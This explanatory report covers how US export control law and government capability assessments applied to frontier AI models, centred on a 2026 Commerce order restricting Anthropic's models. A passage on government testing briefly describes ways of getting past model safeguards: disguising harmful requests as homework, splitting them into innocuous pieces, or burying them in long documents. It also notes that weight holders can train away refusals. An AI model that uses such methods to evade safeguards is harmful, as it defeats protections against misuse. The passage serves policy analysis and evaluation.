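# How US government assessments of AI capability bear on export controls for AI models

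## What are export controls, and how can an AI model fall under them?

On June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department used export control law to order the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. No administration had previously enforced that law against access to an AI model. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce withdrew the restriction 18 days later.

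### The statute, the agency and the rules

Export controls are government restrictions on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or on sharing some of that knowledge with foreigners inside the country. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how three US departments divide the work. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and Commerce handles commercial items that could also serve as weapons or help to make them. These commercial items are usually called "dual-use". Examples include a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles, and a program that finds security holes in software, which people can use either to fix the holes or to break in.

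Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its core grant of power, the U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President*, directs the president to control the movement of "items" under US jurisdiction, along with some activities of Americans abroad, such as work on foreign missiles or for foreign intelligence services. An item can be a commodity, software or "technology". Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*, technology includes information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so a blueprint counts as technology and an explanation over the phone can too.

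Under section 4813 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and another of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary can also require licences, attach conditions to them and revoke them. Congress has set a policy that the government is to use export controls only to the extent necessary, and only after full consideration of the effect on the US economy.

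The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), rules on licence applications and pursues violators. BIS has jurisdiction over items "subject to the EAR", a term defined in *Part 734* of the regulations. It covers everything inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is in the world. It also covers some foreign-made goods, if they contain enough controlled American parts or were made using certain American technology. Published information and published software are excluded, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download their weights.

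BIS could require a licence for any item that is subject to the EAR, but not every such item needs one. Many ordinary commercial goods are labelled EAR99, which means they are within BIS's jurisdiction but not on any control list, and they can usually be exported without a licence.

### Four ways to export something

The rules cover four kinds of transaction, and in two of them nothing crosses a border. Suppose a company in Ohio makes industrial pumps.

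- **Export.** The company ships a pump to a dairy in Brazil, or emails the design drawings there.
- **Reexport.** The dairy sends the pump on to a firm in Chile. The pump is of US origin, so American rules follow it.
- **In-country transfer.** The dairy sells the pump to a chemical plant in the next town. The pump has stayed in Brazil, but its end user and its end use have changed.
- **Deemed export.** The company hires an engineer from India on a temporary visa and shows her the drawings in Ohio. The law treats this as an export to India.

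Whether a release counts as a deemed export depends on who receives it. Under ECRA, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, such as refugees. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology laboratories and computer firms among the typical holders of deemed-export licences. The rule covers the release of technology or source code, not the use of a finished product. The Indian engineer can therefore operate the pump without a deemed export taking place. The company makes one only if it lets her see the drawings, explains the design to her, or allows her to inspect the pump closely enough to learn the controlled technology. BIS also excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which software runs.

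All four terms applied in a June case involving export restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction, the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* listed export, reexport, in-country transfer and deemed export. It also listed deemed reexport, which is the release of technology abroad to a national of a third country. Because the order covered deemed exports, it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

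### Lists, end uses and letters

BIS can require a licence because of what an item is, or because of where it is going and who will use it there.

The first method works through the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes a class of items, often by technical measurements. An exporter compares its product with the entry and checks the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. Everyone who sells the same thing faces the same rule. BIS can also control items temporarily under the 0Y521 series while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this series for AI models once it has decided which technical parameters concern it.

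The second method applies regardless of an item's specifications. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, section 744.22 of the EAR, requires a licence for *any* item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is meant for a military-intelligence service of China, Russia or one of several other countries. Even an office printer needs a licence if it is sold to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the application. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking.

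Commerce can send a company an is-informed letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for the exports stated in the letter. One reason for these letters is that most exporters cannot find out what American intelligence agencies know about their customers. ECRA allows such individual notice in general terms, and several provisions of the EAR apply it to particular dangers. For instance, under section 744.22(b), BIS may send a letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with military intelligence in one of the named countries, even if the exporter did not know of that risk.

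BIS (2024) told industry that a letter specifies which items or activities need a licence, what policy officials will use to review applications, and how to apply. A company that ignores its letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach of the EAR. The requirement binds only the recipient, so a competitor with an almost identical product can carry on selling unless it gets its own letter.

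Is-informed letters are quick and private. They can also cover items that no rule previously controlled, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that a letter does not require formal sign-off from State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that step makes letters useful in an emergency, but it also removes most of the occasions on which someone might question the judgement behind them.

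Until June 2026 the best-known letters concerned chips. On August 26, 2022 the government told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 processors to China or Russia, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). A public rule on chips for China followed on October 7. In April 2025 Nvidia received another such notice, for sending its H20 chip to China. NVIDIA (2025) reported a resulting $4.5 billion charge that quarter for surplus stock and purchase commitments.

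Commerce often sends a private letter first and publishes a rule later, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. But it sometimes publishes a rule without a publicly known letter before it. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports one such rule, published in November 2026, on sales of AI chips to overseas data centres. Any chip seller can read that rule and work out how it applies to them.

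The June order to Anthropic was also an is-informed letter, but it was broader than the chip letters. Nvidia's 2022 notice covered particular chips going to two countries, while Anthropic's order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Germans, and rested partly on a provision about military intelligence in places like China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a requirement that broad on those grounds.

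### What exactly would Commerce be controlling?

The export is harder to identify for an AI model than for a pump, because a control on "the model" could cover its weights, its source code, its answers or access to it. Different people hold or see each of these.

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run a private copy. Users of a hosted model reach it over the internet, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, regards weights as the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights of a hosted model would restrict the developer's foreign employees rather than ordinary users, and Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees may be the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.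 Commerce's January 2025 rule also targeted weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

Source code is the set of programs that engineers write to train and run the model. The developer's technical staff see it, but customers do not. Congress and BIS both name source code in their definitions of a deemed export. The code is worth less to an adversary than the weights, because someone who stole only the code would still have to find the data and pay for the computing power to train a model.

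The user sees the model's answers, and the provider can keep copies. Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention period for Fable customers' data to investigate misuse, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Most answers, such as a soup recipe, don't raise export control issues because they aren't necessary for the development of anything on the control list. Working code for breaking into a computer network might be, and Rozenshtein argues that the EAR's definition of technology could arguably include such answers. Mayer Brown sees a gap in the argument as applied to the models themselves, because technology has to be *for* some item under Commerce's jurisdiction and the June letter did not identify one.

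Access is the ability to send requests to a hosted model and get answers back. A customer with an account can use the model but cannot copy it or look inside it, and loses access if the provider closes the account. A control on access affects the public more broadly than the other three controls, because it stops harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Whether access is an export is in dispute. Export control specialists told Reuters that companies generally let people use AI models remotely rather than exporting them, and that the regulations do not control remote use, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

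Mayer Brown reads the June order as covering both the models and access to them, though it allows for a narrower reading on which Commerce was really concerned with offensive answers. Which reading is right affects what officials need to find out. Someone who holds the weights can train away a model's refusals and run it without the provider's filters, so officials need to know what the model can do with no safeguards. A customer with an account uses the model with its safeguards in place, so officials need to know how well those safeguards work. Much of the argument between Anthropic and the government in June was about whether a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards gave users anything dangerous.

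### Two kinds of capability assessment

"Capability" has two meanings in this field, and they call for different evidence.

One question is what a given model can do, such as whether it can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Officials can investigate this directly by giving the model tasks and having testers try to defeat its safeguards. Kessler told the House committee that this work belongs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, and not to BIS. Each result applies to one model in one configuration at one time.

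The other kind of assessment measures how far a rival country's developers have come. It covers the industry's best models, its chips and engineers, and how many months it trails American firms. Some of the evidence comes from testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Much of it has to come from other sources, because foreign companies don't have to show the US government their unreleased work. ECRA makes this kind of assessment relevant too. Before Commerce controls an emerging technology, the government must consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries. The Secretary must also have a process for judging whether foreign items are good and plentiful enough to make an American control pointless.

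Neither assessment can replace the other. A model might be very good at breaking into networks while a foreign rival is just as good. A licence requirement would then drive away the American company's customers and keep little from an adversary. Another model might be unremarkable by American standards but well ahead of anything a particular hostile government could get. A test score alone does not distinguish these cases.

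Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised both matters with Lutnick six days after the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, they asked for the technical evaluations and adversarial testing reports behind the decision, and for the names of those who took part. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had evaluated all of them against the same standard.

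## Where does the law call for a judgement about capability?

ECRA requires officials to judge what others could do with an item, although it does not mention artificial intelligence and has no rules on how to measure what a technology can do. The policy Congress set out in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) allows controls on items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential of any other ...", to the detriment of US security. Controls should also focus on technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat".

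Deciding whether an AI model would make a "significant contribution" to a country's military potential means comparing what the model can do with what the country can already do. Suppose a model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations. How much it would add to a foreign army's military potential depends on which flaws the army's own hackers can already find. Officials therefore need to assess both the model and the country that might get it. Both assessments come up again in the more specific provisions, which differ in their wording and in who must make the judgement.

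### Identifying an emerging technology

Section 4817 of the U.S. Code requires the president to lead a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies, together with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the heads of other agencies where appropriate. A technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States" and fall outside the critical technologies that existing rules already cover, such as weapons and nuclear equipment. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational", which leaves the agencies a good deal of discretion.

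The agencies must use several sources of information, including public information, classified information (such as that provided by the Director of National Intelligence), material from government reviews of foreign investment in American companies, and advice from Commerce's technical advisory committees. One of these committees, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, must identify technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. At least half of its members should hold security clearances so that they can see the classified material. Because the list of sources is open-ended, the agencies could also use a CAISI test report, but section 4817 does not require anyone to commission one.

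The agencies must then consider how the technology is developing in foreign countries, how a control might affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread abroad. Testing an American model does not settle any of these questions. The effects at home include lost sales and research that stops because foreign staff can no longer work on the model. How well a control would work depends partly on whether foreign buyers can get something similar elsewhere.

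Cremean treats these factors as a three-part test for any AI export control and argues that many controls on AI software would fail it. The test is reasonable as a guide to good policy but weaker as a legal barrier, because the agencies only have to "take into account" the factors. They could conclude that a control would do little to slow a foreign rival and still impose it.

Finally, the process must include "a notice and comment period". The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires American agencies to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before it takes effect. ECRA exempts most export control work from that requirement and from the same Act's provisions on court review, but Congress restored part of the requirement in section 4817. Comments could provide useful evidence about capability. For example, a competitor might point out that its own model, already sold in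 many countries, can do the same things as the technology being considered for control. But section 4817 does not specify whether the comment period must come before a control takes effect, or whether each technology needs its own.

Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must set "appropriate controls" on it. With some exceptions, it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including China, which is under an arms embargo. Commerce must consider who might use the technology and for what when deciding whether to go further. The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant multilateral regimes, which are groups of countries that agree on common control lists. If a regime has not adopted the proposal after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security justifies continuing the US controls alone.

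Under one exception, Commerce can choose whether to require a licence when a company sells or licenses a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers. A widely sold AI product might fit that description.

### Can Commerce act before the agencies have identified anything?

A process with at least four departments and a comment period is slow, and Congress allowed for "interim controls". Its example, "informing a person that a license is required for export", describes an is-informed letter. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter to Anthropic cited the power to impose interim controls, in section 4817(b)(1), as one of its two legal grounds.

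Under section 4817, Commerce is to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and interim controls are one way of doing so. The natural reading is that an interim control applies between the identification of a technology and the publication of a permanent rule on it. On that reading, Commerce could not use section 4817 to send a letter about a model unless the interagency process had already identified that model or the kind of technology it belongs to.

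In Commerce's favor, the statute does not prescribe any form for an identification. The agencies could agree on one in a classified meeting, and Commerce could send the letter the next day and invite comments later. The agencies could also identify a broad class, such as models that can carry out cyberattacks, so that a new model in that class would not need its own decision. And an interim power would be of little use in an emergency if Commerce had to wait for months of public comment before using it.

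Under these arguments, the process would be shorter, but Commerce would still need to point to a decision that the agencies had reached together, and the public would still have to get a comment period at some stage. The narrower reading is better because the phrase "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" would have no effect if Commerce needed no identification at all.

This may matter less in practice, because ECRA contains a second power to send letters. Section 4813(a)(15) requires the Secretary to maintain processes for telling people, "individually by specific notice", that they need a licence to export. This power is not limited to emerging technologies, and the Secretary must consult State, Defense and Energy but does not need their consent. A letter that fails under section 4817 might therefore be valid on other grounds, if Commerce can meet the test in one of the regulations that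 provide for such letters.

The four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June raised the same issue. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what authority it had to bypass that process. They also asked whether Commerce was relying on section 4813(a)(15).

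### The 2018 request for comments

Commerce started work on section 4817 about three months after ECRA became law. On November 19, 2018, its Bureau of Industry and Security published *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), an early notice of the kind agencies issue before they have a rule to propose. AI was among the technologies whose security impact the government had not yet evaluated, according to Digital Watch's *The US government is considering controls on exports of emerging technologies*. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2018) advised AI companies to consider commenting and to prepare for controls. The comment period was initially 30 days, and the Bureau extended it in December.

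BIS asked for criteria for recognising technologies that are essential to national security, and offered examples of what might qualify. The Benton Institute's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) reproduces them: potential applications in conventional weapons, intelligence collection, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or the possibility of giving the United States "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage". These are very broad. Speech recognition and a good search engine both have potential applications in intelligence collection. Someone drafting a control would still have had to decide how capable a system must be to qualify.

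BIS expected the exercise to lead to proposed rules for new entries on the control list, but it produced little for AI. In August 2020, Commerce also asked for comments on foundational technologies. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, later criticised Commerce for not carrying out the 2018 mandate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. Writing in 2025, Cremean still found the United States slow to put AI on the control lists. The few controls on AI software were narrow, and most of the effort had gone into hardware.

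### The 0Y521 series and the 2020 software control

In 2012, BIS created the 0Y521 series, its holding category for items without a permanent entry. The Y stands for a letter that varies by kind of item, with equipment under 0A521, materials under 0C521 and software under 0D521.

Defense and State must agree before Commerce can use the series. Under the eCFR's *Regional stability*, the item must provide "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States". Commerce can also list an item for foreign policy reasons, which requires no finding about capability. A listed item needs a licence for every destination except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. Reviewers consider each application on its merits and ask whether the export could upset a region's military balance.

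The listing lasts a year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has proposed a matching control to a multilateral regime. After three years, BIS can extend it further only if the head of BIS determines that doing so is in the national interest and publishes that determination. If BIS neither extends the listing nor moves the item to a permanent entry, the item returns to EAR99.

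On January 6, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the series to control a kind of AI software. *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered programs for training a neural network to find objects in satellite pictures and similar data. The rule took effect that day, and BIS accepted comments until March 6. At the time, the rule required a licence for every country except Canada.

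The rule applied only to software with all four of these features:

1. It has a graphical interface in which a user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to build up positive and negative examples.
2. It adjusts the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains a network to detect the object from those examples.
4. It identifies objects in new images by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples.

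All four describe how the software works, not how well. A mediocre program with these features needed a licence, while a program that found every missile launcher in a province by some other method did not. Even a better version of the mediocre program could avoid the requirement if its makers left out the graphical interface. Such a description helps exporters because they can quickly check a product against it, without running a test or guessing what an official would think of the result.

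Sources disagree on whether this was a use of section 4817. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), a law firm's note from the day the rule appeared, distinguished the rule from the AI controls that BIS was still studying under ECRA. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) called the software an emerging technology and described the agency's actions as "consistent with" section 4817. Akin Gump's view fits the original rule better, because the rule records the agreement of Defense and State, as the 0Y521 procedure requires, but does not mention section 4817 or any weighing of foreign development and domestic effects.

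The control seems to have lapsed. Within its first year, the government proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. But the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited discussions in 2021 left too little time for the proposal. BIS extended the listing twice, the second time to January 6, 2023. The text of the regulation in late June 2026, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still shows that expiry date and no amendment after January 2022. The entry remains in the table, but this is weak evidence that the control is still in force, because the table also still lists an epoxy with an expiry date in 2016. Unless another entry covers it, the software has probably been EAR99 since January 2023.

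### An unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use

The other legal ground for the June letter was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, one of the controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2021 in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. Under it, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" because of an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to, a military-intelligence end use or end user. Diversion means that the item ends up with someone other than the stated customer.

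BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. The countries of concern are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Civilian spy agencies, such as China's Ministry of State Security, fall under a neighbouring section. A military-intelligence end *use* covers only work on items from the military control lists in support of such an organisation, so using an AI model to sort through stolen emails might not qualify. This rarely matters, because the rule also applies when there is a risk that the item will reach the organisation itself.

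This test sets no minimum capability. But capability affects whether a risk is "unacceptable", since most people would judge a risk by how much harm could follow as well as by how likely it is. Most people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that Russian military intelligence gets hold of an American printer, but the same chance might be too high for a model that could shut down a power grid.

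An official who takes this view can justify a letter with strong evidence about a model and weak evidence about where it is going. The regulation does not rule that out, because it does not define "unacceptable", set a minimum probability or list the evidence that BIS must consider. But some evidence of a path to a military-intelligence service is surely necessary, or the provision would allow BIS to control any powerful technology just by noting that a hostile army would want it. The four members of Congress asked Commerce for the factual basis of its finding on this point.

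BIS can give notice under section 744.22(b) by private letter, by amending the EAR or by publishing a separate notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The legal test is the same for all three, so BIS can choose whether to keep the notice secret.

### Reviewing a licence application

When an export requires a licence, the exporter can apply for one, and officials then consider a single proposed transaction with a named customer. Under part 750 of the EAR, *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks at the item, its intended use and the reliability of everyone involved. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though they can tell BIS to handle some types without them. Defense is mainly interested in items controlled for national security or regional stability, and Energy in those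 that could help make nuclear weapons.

If the departments disagree, the application moves up through a series of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS approves, proposes to refuse, returns the application or refers it to other departments | 9 days |
| Departmental review | Each department recommends approval or refusal | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, after hearing the departments | 14 days |
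| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board, chaired by the Secretary of Commerce | Majority vote | 11 days |
| President | The president | None stated |

A department that loses at any of the three committee stages has five days to appeal. The limits add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for settling an application or sending it to the president. In practice it can take longer, because some delays don't count towards the limit, for example while BIS checks on a foreign buyer or waits for the applicant to answer questions.

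The chair of the Operating Committee normally decides disputes, but under ECRA, disputes over emerging or foundational technology, jet engine parts and communications satellites "may be decided by majority vote". If an AI model counted as an emerging technology, the other departments could therefore outvote Commerce at this first committee stage.

Reviewers must consider intelligence in these reviews. For technology identified under section 4817, the Secretary of Commerce must consider any information the Director of National Intelligence provides about a threat from the proposed export, and the Director must provide it if the Secretary asks. For all other items, part 750 directs BIS to "review any available intelligence information". Neither provision mentions technical tests. Reviewers may read a CAISI report on a model if one exists, but no rule requires them to ask for one.

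A department that recommends refusing an application must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If it fails to do so within 30 days, it is treated as having no objection. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, and what changes might make it reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. If BIS does not reverse its decision, the refusal becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

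### Following one test result through the system

Suppose CAISI tests a new model from a company in Denver. With its safeguards off and no human help, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network in seven out of ten attempts, while a team of defenders tries to keep it out. The company wants to sell a copy of the weights to an electricity supplier in Germany, which would use the model to look for security holes in its own systems. The weights themselves would go abroad, so the case does not depend on whether remote access is an export. Commerce wants to control the model.

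It could start with a list entry. The quickest kind is a 0Y521 listing, which requires Defense and State to agree and BIS to publish the entry in the *Federal Register*. ECRA also requires the government to give two congressional committees advance notice, with an explanation, whenever it proposes to amend the EAR. The agencies must conclude that the model gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, unless they rely on foreign policy reasons. The Denver model's seven break-ins out of ten in CAISI's test are good evidence that it is powerful, but they are evidence of an advantage only if other countries have nothing as good, which the test cannot show.

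BIS would also have to describe the item. The rules for the series allow it to list a product by model number. Such an entry would be easy to write, but the company could escape it by releasing a new version with a different number. A broader description would have to turn the test into something that every developer can apply. "Able to attack a defended network unaided" is too vague, because it doesn't specify the network, its defences, how many attempts the model gets or how much computing power it can use on each. Another company with a similar model would have to run the test itself to find out whether it needed a licence, and it might get a different answer from CAISI's. Mayer Brown's suggestion of a 0Y521 entry for AI models depends on BIS being able to settle on such parameters.

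Before a technology could be listed under section 4817, the president's interagency process would have to identify it as essential to national security, after considering its development abroad, how a control would affect American developers, and whether the control would be likely to work. The public would also have a chance to comment. CAISI's result would be one piece of evidence among many, and the statute does not specify how strong the case must be.

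Alternatively, Commerce could send the Denver company an is-informed letter under section 744.22(b). According to Kessler in S&P Global, no other department has to sign it. Commerce doesn't have to publish anything. The Boston company would be unaffected and might not hear about the letter.

Commerce can send the letter only if there is an unacceptable risk that the weights will reach military intelligence in one of the ten countries. The test result explains why Russia's GRU would want the weights, but not how it would get them from a German electricity supplier. The letter would be easy to defend if Commerce had evidence that the supplier has poor security and Russian hackers have broken in before, or an intelligence report naming a buyer who has been asking the supplier's engineers for copies. Without such evidence, Commerce would be relying almost entirely on the severity of the harm,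 and the same argument would cover a sale to any customer in any country.

Then the company applies for a licence to supply the German electricity supplier. BIS, Defense, Energy and State can all review the application, and they can use the disputes procedure if they disagree. The test result matters less at this stage because it would be the same for every customer. Reviewers would spend more time on who owns the electricity supplier, where it would keep the weights and which employees could copy them.

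What the company has to prove depends on how Commerce imposed the control. Under a 0Y521 listing, reviewers start without a presumption either way, and a German electricity supplier with good security has a fair chance of approval. Under the letter, they start from a presumption of denial, which the company would have to overcome by showing that the risk of diversion is small. That presumption makes sense for a sale to the GRU but is much harder to justify for a customer whom nobody suspects of anything. The application must also include everything the company knows about the military-intelligence use of the item, which in this case may be nothing.

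The public would probably not see any of this. ECRA keeps licence applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest, although the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can obtain them. The company might not see CAISI's report either, since BIS can cite security grounds for withholding its specific reasons for refusing a licence. The company would then have to dispute a test without knowing which network the model attacked or what the defenders were allowed to do.

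## Who in the US government assesses AI models, and what do they test?

BIS decides whether an AI model needs an export licence, but its head, Jeffrey Kessler, says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for testing models. In June 2026 President Trump also gave a large part of the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks. The NSA's director now decides how good at hacking a model must be before the government asks for early access to it.

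### CAISI and its agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It tests American companies' unreleased models under agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

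NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that CAISI would carry out "pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research" with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 policy programme. Its mandate therefore comes from the executive branch, and a later Secretary could widen or narrow it without going to Congress. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering some form of pre-clearance for new models.

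Before a release, CAISI tests whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to supply versions without safeguards, according to a summary of HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts*. The tests take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). This would let testers use classified material, such as a software flaw that an intelligence agency has found and nobody has fixed.

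CAISI also tests models that are already public. It doesn't need the developer's permission if the weights are open. NIST lists an evaluation of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among CAISI's work.

### Testing what a model can do, and testing what it will do

If a tester asks a hosted model to break into a hospital's patient records and the model refuses, the tester learns something about the model's safeguards but not whether the model could have broken in.

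To measure a model's underlying hacking capability, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests, because a model that refuses may fail a test it could have passed. They put this version in a simulated network with the tools a hacker would use and count how often it breaks in. They also need to give it good instructions, plenty of computing power and many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same. If the model still fails, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability.

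To test the safeguards, government testers attack the version of the product that customers use. They might present a harmful request as a homework exercise, split it into harmless-looking pieces or hide it in a long document. They then assess how much effort the attack took and what the model produced. An attack can get past the safeguards and still give an attacker nothing new, for example if the model only repeats a hacking technique from a textbook.

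A model can look safe on a capability test and unsafe on a safeguard test, or the reverse. A weak model with poor safeguards is easy to trick but not much use to a criminal. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safe to offer over the internet but become dangerous if someone steals its weights.

Safeguard test results also go out of date faster than capability test results. A developer can add a filter overnight, so an earlier safeguard test may no longer describe the product. The capabilities of a fixed set of weights change more slowly, mainly as people find better ways to use them.

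Anyone with an account can test a hosted model's safeguards, but a proper test of its capabilities usually needs the developer's help, because only the developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse requests. Developers therefore have some control over what the government can find out. If one left its agreement with CAISI, officials could still test the safeguards on its public product, but they would know much less about what the model can do.

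### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers section 3, which covers the release of frontier models, to be the most consequential part for AI developers.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA defends the government's civilian networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure defend theirs. The departments had 60 days to complete two tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as August 1.

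They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and design a voluntary framework under which developers can bring their models to the government. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring them. A model that crosses a threshold on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model". The order does not give the tasks, the scores or the threshold.

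The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science and technology assistant and the head of CISA. It isn't entirely clear what this determination covers. Read literally, the sentence is about where the threshold lies, and the order does not spell out who then applies it to a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the NSA to do both, and objects that nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch its errors. The NSA probably does have both jobs, since whoever holds the secret tests is the obvious party to run them. The objection goes a little too far, because CISA has relevant expertise and the order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers, who know their own models better than anyone.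 But the NSA can overrule both CISA and the developers, and it decides how much they see.

Commerce has only a small part in this. The three departments must consult its Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the process, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce about the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI or BIS. BIS looks to CAISI for technical judgements, but the president has given the most important judgement about hacking to a different department.

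The threshold also covers only hacking. If CAISI found that a model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the model would still not be a covered frontier model unless it was also very good at hacking.

Part of the purpose is to give powerful models to defenders early. Homeland Security, through CISA, must make it easier for government agencies and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteer, to check newly found software flaws and coordinate the fixes. A high score on the benchmark could be a reason to give defenders early access to a model, and also a reason for an export control, which would aim to keep the model away from certain foreigners.

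### Thirty days of access

An earlier draft of the order asked developers for 90 days of access to a model, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final version asks for up to 30 days.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to a few banks and utilities on October 31 and to the public in December. In September it asks the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, and the government says yes. The developer then gives the government access from October 1, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security and intellectual property. During that time they also choose together the "trusted partners" who will get the model on October 31. The 30-day period ends on that date, and the order sets no further waiting period before the public release.

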